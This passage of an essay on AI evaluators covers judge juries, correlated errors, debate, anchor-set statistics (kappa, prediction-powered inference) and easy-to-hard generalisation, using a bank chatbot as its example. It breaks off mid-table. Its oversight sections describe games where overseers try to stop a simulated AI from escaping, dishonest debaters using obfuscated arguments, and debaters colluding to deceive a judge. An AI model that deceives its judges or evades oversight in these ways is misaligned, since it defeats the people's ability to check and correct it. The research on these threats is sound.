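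Lee and colleagues are more cautious about high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they think the gold standard should be the preferences of human experts trained to follow strict policies. Bai and colleagues also warn that if developers need less human feedback, they can more easily release a system that people haven't tested or observed closely, and its failures may then surprise them.

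## The view that AI evaluators can check one another

Written principles and human labels both leave people at the end of the chain. Some researchers hope to rely on people much less by having AI evaluators check one another, which means rejecting premise 4's ban on circles. They argue that a group of evaluators can be more trustworthy than any of its members if the members make different mistakes and training rewards them for exposing them in each other.

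### How thermometers improved without a true temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes an encouraging precedent in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers contained different fluids, such as mercury, alcohol and air. Even when calibrated to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, they gave different readings in between. To find out which fluid expanded evenly, a physicist needed to know the true temperature, which only a thermometer could measure.

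In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when he changed the density of the air inside them, so he preferred air. His test showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. In the longer process that Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The first standard of temperature was the human sense of hot and cold, which thermometers now override.

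Regnault had two advantages over the bank. Water froze and boiled regardless of what any thermometer showed, and his instruments did not influence one another's readings. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

### Juries of models

The simplest way to combine AI evaluators is a jury, in which several judge models mark the same answer and the majority decides. Suppose the bank has three judges, each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

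Independence matters even more when the judges are unanimous. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time are all wrong on only 0.8% of answers, so their unanimous pass-or-fail verdicts are right 98.5% of the time. If the judges always err together, every verdict is unanimous and 20% are wrong. Each judge also has to do better than chance, because a majority of three independent judges that are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

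The rate at which independent judges agree can reveal their accuracy without an answer key, which is a good reason to take mutual checking seriously. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, above one half, on good and bad answers alike. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is a = p² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². Measuring a doesn't require knowing any correct answers. If two judges agree on 68% of answers, then 2p − 1 is 0.6 and p is 80%. With three judges of unequal ability, the three pairwise rates of agreement are enough to find the accuracy of each.

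For this calculation, the bank has to assume that its judges do better than guessing, because the equation has a second solution, p = 20%. Judges that are right 20% of the time agree as often as judges that are right 80% of the time. The bank also has to assume that the judges err independently. If they were right 80% of the time but always erred together, they would agree 100% of the time, and the calculation would give their accuracy as 100%.

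### How often the judges err together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine judge models from seven families were. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

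The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to be right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets.

The average judge, however, scored only about 67.5%, so a bank that picked one at random would probably have done better with the panel. Kohli makes a similar point about an earlier and more successful panel of small models, whose designers compared it with the average judge instead of the best one. But finding the best judge takes human labels, so a jury is a reasonable choice for someone who has none.

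Using a more varied set of judges helps less than its supporters hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on pairs of answers from RewardBench, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Polling one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) polled each judge several times with some randomness in its replies. The error correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. On a deliberately tricky benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

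Replacing the judge also did not reliably help in their tests. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on the same benchmark to 61.7%, but none of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant gain. No judge was best on all four of their datasets.

Errors that AI judges share are not always the judges' fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident mistakes by a cheaper kind of judge and checked how three language models handled the same cases. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. One explanation is that the written criterion pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another. If so, the fault in some of these cases may lie in the label or the criterion. Either way, the judges' agreement reflects a shared reading of the text and is not independent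 evidence about the answer.

Shared errors also bias judges towards particular models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without giving the judges an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to each judge by how much their answers to multiple-choice versions overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice versions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference was weaker but still present after they controlled for accuracy. So a bank that uses a different company's model as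 its judge may not have removed the bias.

Goel and colleagues also found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, juries of models will become less useful as people depend on them more. But the study covered multiple-choice answers and established correlations, not causes, and it may be possible to train models to make different errors. The results suggest some benefit to doing so, since a model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two made different errors.

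### Fourteen judges against human labels

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of mutual checking with human labels. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged whether every model's comments were valid. The study aimed to estimate the share of a model's comments that were valid. People had labelled between 873 and 1,230 comments from each of six models.

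The judges were far too lenient. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than a quarter of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. The same failure would follow from Mahran's rule that a new judge adds discrimination only if it distinguishes cases the others don't.

| Method | Use of human labels | Largest error in the estimated share |
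|---|---|---|
| Majority of 14 judges | None | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any four judges | To choose the number four | 2.8 points |
| Statistical correction | None | 15.8 points |
| Statistical correction | Five labelled sets | 1.2 points |

The voting figures come from data in which the researchers had repaired many badly formatted verdicts. Without the repairs, majority voting was off by up to 14.8 points.

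The correction estimates each judge's leniency and adjusts for it. Without human labels, it had to rely on how often each judge passed each model's comments, much as the bank could rely on rates of agreement. Its estimates often left the judges' leniency in place, for the same reason that judges who always make the same errors look perfect. With just one labelled set, the correction matched the best voting rule.

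The correction's advantage is probably smaller than the gap between 2.8 and 1.2 points, because 2.8 is the worst error on any of the six labelled models, while 1.2 is an average over runs that each left out one model and predicted its result. But on unrepaired data, the correction with five labelled sets did better even in its worst run than the best voting rule, which had an error of 4.4 points.

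The five labelled sets also required a fair amount of human work. They contain about 4,700 to 5,100 labels, and labelling five of the six models took the researchers an estimated 200 person-hours. The study covers one task, and its methods estimate an average, so a student can't use them to find out whether a particular comment is wrong. The study is good evidence that comparing these judges' verdicts could not reveal their common bias, but weaker evidence about judges with less in common. A majority vote within 4.8 points of the truth would be accurate enough for some purposes.

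### Checks that need no right answer

Some mistakes can be found without an answer key. If the bank's judge passes one answer that gives the overdraft fee as £25 and another that gives it as £35, for the same account on the same day, it has made at least one mistake, whatever the fee is. Such checks are attractive for tasks where people can't supply the correct answer, and Goel and colleagues recommend them for AI evaluators.

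Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that an AI judge is accurate, especially when the check only repeats the same question. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdict when shown the same item again. But it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, and it had the third-lowest agreement with the correct labels on a hard benchmark. Swapping the answers exposed the position bias, so different consistency checks can catch different faults. The researchers tested the models with their built-in reasoning switched off, and some might do better with it on.

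*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proves that a judge's reliability and validity do not bound each other, so a judge that always picks the longer answer can be perfectly consistent and still useless.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) goes beyond using consistency to catch mistakes and trains a model on labels the model produces itself, with no human labels for the task. The method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. For each example, it computes the probability the model gives that label, given all the other examples and their labels. A set's score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "true". Without this penalty, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

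The search usually starts with about eight random labels. It picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

On questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems, this method matched training on the benchmarks' own labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless answer, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. It was also 80% accurate at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, compared with 60% for human annotators. A chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method matched, on average, one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.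 An AI reward model gave those scores, so the chatbot result depends on another AI evaluator.

Human judgment enters this apparently successful circle in several ways. The models had already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from human-written text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which offers a theory of such methods, therefore calls the coherence step unsupervised but the whole training process semi-supervised. The researchers also chose the question for the model to answer and used benchmark labels to test whether the method worked.

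Wen and colleagues demonstrate the method's main limit. They built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A bank could probably use the method to teach a judge the ordinary meaning of "curt", but it would have to tell the judge about a house rule, such as giving especially brief answers to customers in arrears.

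### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate relies on disagreement between AI systems rather than agreement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

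One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice, one of the agents, states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, the other agent, picks that half. Alice then divides it again. After twenty rounds they are disagreeing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that would take.

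Real debaters don't play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme could require the honest agent to do an impractical amount of computing, and they design versions that avoid this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't refute it concisely.

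Debate can also work when the debaters' errors aren't fully independent, but at least one debater has to detect a flaw before it can point it out. If both have the same outdated fee schedule, neither will point out the wrong fee. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless for settling how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin.

The original proposal keeps a human judge, so it is compatible with premise 5. It uses AI to extend human judgment, and the evidence that this works is fairly good. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three sets of experiments with human and AI judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

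For AI evaluators to check one another through debate, an AI has to judge the debate, and the results with AI judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the humans. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

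*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation, based on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Two of the pairings met neither condition. Later rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique.

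Weak judges may benefit more from collaboration between models than from debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better when the two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse. Yang and colleagues saw gains of up to 31.7 points when a weak judge debated a strong one. They do not attribute these gains to debate, because their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not log how often this happened.

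The bank could try debate, but it would first need to test its judge on questions whose answers the bank already knows, to see whether the judge checks claims or just believes the more confident debater.

### When the evaluator is weaker than the system it checks

AI evaluators may also have to check systems more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to evade it. One game was debate, with the overseer as judge. In the others, the overseer tried to find a hidden flaw in a program, identify the secret enemy in the party game Mafia, or stop a simulated AI from escaping.

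"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" rates overseers and their opponents on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. It also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. More steps helped in games that favoured the overseer, while a single step was best in games that strongly favoured the opponent.

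When the system being checked was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer, oversight with the best number of steps succeeded an estimated 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws, 9.4% in the escape game and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses wins half the time. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

These estimates come from simple games, older models prompted to play villains, and trends that might not continue. They also treat the steps as independent, although a model that shares its overseer's blind spots might pass them on to the next step. Engels and colleagues add that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Nested oversight also starts with a model that people already trust and extends that trust from one model to the next, without explaining why the first one deserves it.

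## How much a human-labelled sample can establish

The usual way to justify trust in a first evaluator is to have people label a sample of the work and compare the evaluator's verdicts with their labels. Developers use this sample, called an anchor set, to measure or correct an AI evaluator. People who accept that the chain of evaluators ends in human judgment disagree about how small the sample can be, and much of that disagreement is about arithmetic.

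Suppose the bank drops its second model and asks its staff to label 300 answers picked at random from the day's 10,000. The staff pass 180 and fail 120. The judge model passes 162 of the 180 good answers, a hit rate of 0.90, and fails 84 of the 120 bad ones, a hit rate of 0.70. The judge passes 66% of all 10,000 answers.

### What agreement leaves out

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. Here it is 246 out of 300, or 82%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. If 90% of a chatbot's answers were good, and a judge passed 90% of them at random without reading any, the judge and the people would also agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers.

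Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that chance would produce, kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c). The staff pass 60% of the sample and the judge passes 66%, so c = 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.532, and kappa is about 0.62. The judge that passes answers at random gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa still doesn't show whether a judge passes too many answers or too few. The bank's judge passes 36 bad answers and fails 18 good ones, so its pass rate is six points too high. A judge that made 27 errors of each kind would also agree with the staff on 246 answers and have a kappa of about 0.63, but its pass rate would be exactly right.

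In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge that agrees with the correct verdicts on a share r of items can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 82% agreement and a true pass rate of 60%, the judge's score for the model could be anywhere from 42% to 78%. Because the error can differ between models, agreement alone guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores are more than 2(1 − r) apart, here 36 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, and separating those would require agreement above 99%. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, to mark the ten best models on that exam, the ranking was badly out of order.

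Reporting the two hit rates separately is more informative, as is adding them and subtracting 1, which gives Youden's J. J is 0.60 for the bank's judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by this measure. Unlike raw agreement, J doesn't depend on what share of the answers are good.

### Two ways to correct the score

The hit rates also let the bank work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

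p = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.60θ

Solving for θ gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%. If q₁ is the hit rate on good answers and q₀ the hit rate on bad ones, the general formula is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

and the denominator is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add confidence intervals. The equation also shows how raw scores mislead. This judge flatters any chatbot whose true rate is below 75% and marks down any chatbot above it, and a true improvement of ten points shows up as only six.

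Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average gap (human minus judge) on the labelled ones, without using the hit rates. The judge passed 66% of all the items and 66% of the 300 labelled ones, while the staff passed 60% of the 300. The gap is −6 points, so the estimate is 66 − 6 = 60%. The method is most useful when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the 300 had happened to include more good items, so that the staff passed 65% of them and the judge passed 69%. The gap would be −4 points and the estimate 66 − 4 = 62%, which is closer to the truth than the staff's 65%.

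The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays because of chance in the sampling. From the staff's labels alone, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 300), or 0.028. For PPI, the gap on a single answer is −1 when the judge passes a bad answer (12% of the time), +1 when it fails a good one (6%), and 0 otherwise. The variance of the gap is therefore 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. Adding the small uncertainty in the judge's own average gives

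√(0.1764 / 300 + 0.2244 / 10,000) ≈ 0.025

The bank would need about 390 labels to reach this precision without the judge, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the number of answers staff must label by about 90.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which gives ordinary PPI. The best weight here is about 0.62. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail verdicts the tuned version is as precise as any such method can be. Their formulas give these results for the bank:

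| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Labels needed to match it without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 66% | 0.005 | None would: it is precise but six points too high |
| 300 staff labels alone | 60% | 0.028 | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | 0.037 | About 180 |
| PPI | 60% | 0.025 | About 390 |
| PPI++ | 60% | 0.022 | About 480 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the staff's labels, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies every uncertainty in the hit rates. According to Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge with equal hit rates on good and bad answers can beat the labels alone by this method only if those rates are above about 85% and the true pass rate is not too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though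 Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

Like the correction that Jain and colleagues tested, these corrections fix only an average. The judge still passes about 1,200 bad answers a day, and the bank doesn't know which they are. The sample also shrinks quickly when the bank looks at one kind of answer. If 5% of the questions are about overdrafts, the staff have labelled only about 15 of them, and the margin of error on those is roughly 25 percentage points either way.

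### The factor-of-two limit

More machine verdicts would hardly help, even though they cost almost nothing. With an unlimited supply of machine-judged answers, the bank's 300 human labels would be worth about 490, compared with 480 now.

Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. For the bank's judge, ρ² is about 0.385, so the ceiling is about 1.6. Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is itself right. The labels are then worth at most twice their number, so the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

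The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, an unbiased estimate and a randomly drawn labelled sample. It also compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's score, which makes sense mainly for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The theorem doesn't cover the bank's judge while the chatbot is right 60% of the time, because the judge's agreement rate of 82% is higher. If the chatbot improves to 90% and the judge's hit rates stay the same, the judge will agree with the staff on 88% of answers, so the theorem will apply. The chatbot's improvement will also make the judge less useful, lowering the ceiling to about 1.3.

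Developers face this problem whenever they test a new model that is better than any model available to judge it. Labelling such a model's answers may require specialists, so even half the labels can be expensive. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. On MMLU, using a judge more than doubled the value of human labels only when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the value of human labels nearly doubled in some cases but never fully doubled. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they judge, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

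There are some ways around the limit. A judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts helps a little. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit for PPI from two to four, so the savings can be large where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The bank's overdraft questions are an example, because a judge given the fee schedule should rarely be wrong. Choosing which items to label instead of drawing them at random may also help, but one such strategy, sampling separately from different groups of items, rarely beat the factor of two for frontier models in Dorner and colleagues' tests.

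Giving up the demand for an unbiased estimate and trusting a judge known to be accurate still requires labels for the model being evaluated, because those labels are how we know the judge is accurate. Dorner and colleagues construct cases in which the judge's average is exactly right but using its verdicts does not reduce the number of labels needed, because estimating its bias is as hard as estimating the score directly.

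### One anchor set for two chatbots

Labelling costs the bank less if it can reuse the labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to allow this, because once the bank knows its judge's hit rates it could apply them to any chatbot, but those rates may depend on which chatbot wrote the answers.

Suppose the bank tries a new chatbot that gives good answers 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the old one, but writes more persuasively. The judge now catches only half of the bad answers, so it passes 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 72% of all answers. The bank corrects this with the judge's old pass rates for good and bad answers and gets (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70%. It concludes that the new chatbot is ten points better, when it is five points worse. The uncorrected scores, 72% against 66%, would have misled the bank by less.

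Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. He compared answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the judges did about as well on one model's answers as on the other's. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing, and a correction that shared one set of labels between the two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels. This is sensible, but measuring J takes labels for each model, which removes much of the saving. PPI avoids the problem because it needs labelled answers from each model anyway.

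### Proving that a model is good enough

Sometimes the bank needs only good evidence that failures are below some limit, not an estimate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) design a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. The test assumes that the model is unacceptable, and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. It aims to certify an unacceptable model at most, say, 5% of the time.

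Suppose a regulator requires that fewer than 10% of answers be bad, and the chatbot has improved, so the staff now fail only 20 of their 300. The judge still fails 70% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. It would therefore fail 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 16% of the answers from a chatbot exactly at the limit. The test lowers this threshold to about 12.8% to allow for chance, mostly in the 300 labels used to estimate the judge's rates. The judge fails 14% of the 10,000 answers, which is above the threshold, so the chatbot isn't certified.

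The staff's labels alone would have certified it, because the threshold without the judge is about 7.1% of the 300, or 21 answers, and the staff failed 20. Feng and colleagues show that their test is more likely than the labels alone to certify a good model only if the judge fails bad answers at a much higher rate than good ones. The difference for this judge is well short of what the test requires. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the test did considerably better than labels alone when the judge was reliable. They also measured the power a test loses because it has to estimate the judge's error rates instead of knowing them, which they call the oracle gap. Every practical method they tried lost power this way.

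PPI usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test. They accept the lower power because their method shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps a developer choose a better one. They add that the developer must choose the judge using data not used in the test, because otherwise the judge that looks best may just have been lucky on those items.

Feng and colleagues say in their abstract that the error guarantee holds for finite samples, but their theorem is a little weaker. It bounds the risk at 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow, and they warn that their approximations may fail when the sample is tiny or failures are rare. Rare failures often matter most for safety, and small samples are weak evidence about them by any method. If the staff found no dangerous advice in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 answers a day.

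### When a judge may replace a person

None of these calculations establishes whether a kappa of 0.62 is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a pass-or-fail test that compares the judge with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge is closer to the others. The judge beats that person if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does at least as well and the result is statistically significant. This is repeated for each person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method.

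The test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdsourcing rarely provides. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item and swaps one for the judge's. The judge passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement within the group, adjusted for chance, by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

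Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one dataset and none passing on a dataset about persuasion. Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on images that came with correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A small sample can still mislead. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, the judge had a kappa of 0.40 against the average of the human graders and failed Calderon and colleagues' test. But the test used only 15 answers, so the failure may partly reflect a lack of data.

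A judge that passes the test is about as good as one more person from the same pool, which means little if the people in the pool label poorly. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A judge that passes may still need correction, because it can agree with the people in the pool as often as they agree with one another and still have a bias that doesn't average out.

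### What every method assumes

All these methods assume that the labelled items represent the rest, but in different ways. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that developers often collect labels once and then judge new answers for months. Suppose the chatbot's true rate falls from 60% to 40% because customers start asking harder questions, while the judge's hit rates stay the same. The judge passes 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 54%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct rate, (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 40%, but PPI subtracts the old gap of six points and gives 48%. The Rogan–Gladen correction failed with the persuasive chatbot because the hit rates had changed. The bank can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone which kind of change has happened, and the problem gets worse when the new answers belong to a different kind of task.

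The methods also assume that the labels are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that people have already settled any disagreements. Feng and colleagues say their certificates carry over any bias in the human labels. Suppose the overdraft fee rises to £35, but the staff still use the old schedule and pass 12 answers that say £25. The judge has the new schedule and fails them. PPI counts those 12 correct verdicts as errors by the judge and raises the chatbot's score by four points. Labelling another 3,000 answers from the old schedule would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong score.

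## Whether trust earned on checkable tasks carries over to others

The bank can avoid bad labels on questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgment. Arithmetic can be checked by a program, code by running tests, and forecasts by waiting for the outcome, and a tester who plants an error in an answer knows it is there. Some researchers therefore propose testing an AI evaluator on tasks like these and, if it does well, trusting it on tasks where nobody can supply the correct answer. The bank would test its judge model on fee questions, using the current schedule, and then rely on it to decide whether an answer was too curt. If this worked, the chain could end in facts instead of people even for tone, and premise 5 would fail far beyond mathematics.

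*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) recommends such tests wherever an ideal evaluator would always get a perfect score. The evaluators it tested scored well below that.

The proposal assumes that success on checkable tasks predicts success on the others. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because that would require the right answers to the uncheckable tasks. Researchers instead take tasks with known answers, train or tune a model on some of them, and test it on the rest. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) acknowledges that this limits its evidence to data that people have labelled reliably. The electrostatic pulses that Weber's critics used for calibration had the same limitation.

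### From easy tasks to hard ones

The earliest work examined whether a model trained on easy or imperfect examples can do well on harder ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In one experiment, which used chess puzzles rated by difficulty, models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles did worse on hard puzzles than the same models trained on puzzles of every difficulty.

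*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* was more encouraging. It found that training on easy data typically recovered 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard data gave over an unsupervised baseline. For example, if the baseline scored 50% on hard questions and training on hard data raised this to 80%, training on easy data would typically have given between 71% and 80%. Easy data could be the better choice when hard labels were noisy or expensive. But the gain may start to shrink once the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones, and the models may have already seen some of the hard questions and their answers.

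These studies mostly concern answering questions, and judging might carry over better. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives some reasons to expect that language models check answers better than they produce them. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a judge chooses between only a few verdicts, while a writer has to get a whole sequence of words right. For many computational problems, checking a solution also takes much less work than finding one. These reasons apply only weakly to judging tone, where there is no answer to recognise.

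*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged whether each of their own steps was correct, with human annotators' verdicts as the standard. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the paper presents as a hopeful sign that a checker needn't be as strong as the system it checks. However, a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures. If 60% of its steps were correct, its approvals would match the annotators' verdicts 60% of the time. So the result shows that the models did better than blanket approval, which is a low bar for a judge.

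### Whether a judge has to know the answer

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, studied how a judge's accuracy depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Each judge chose the better of two responses. Models that solved more of the problems also judged better, and every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95% when the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt. Most of the judges' mistakes therefore seem to have come from not working out the answer. This counts against the proposal, because a judge that does well on fee questions when given the schedule may do so because it has the schedule.

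Even among the problems they could solve, the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2%. In one example, a model correctly solved an algebra problem and got 10, but as a judge it preferred a response that got 4 and criticised the one that got 10.

Sun and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a small judge to solve each problem before giving its verdict, and rewarding it for both the solution and the verdict. Because they varied the training data, their study is the most direct test here of whether judging skill carries over from checkable tasks. They scored the judge on pairs of answers where one was objectively correct and on pairs where people had stated a preference. Random guessing would score about 50% on either kind.

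| Training data | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on human preference |
|---|---|---|
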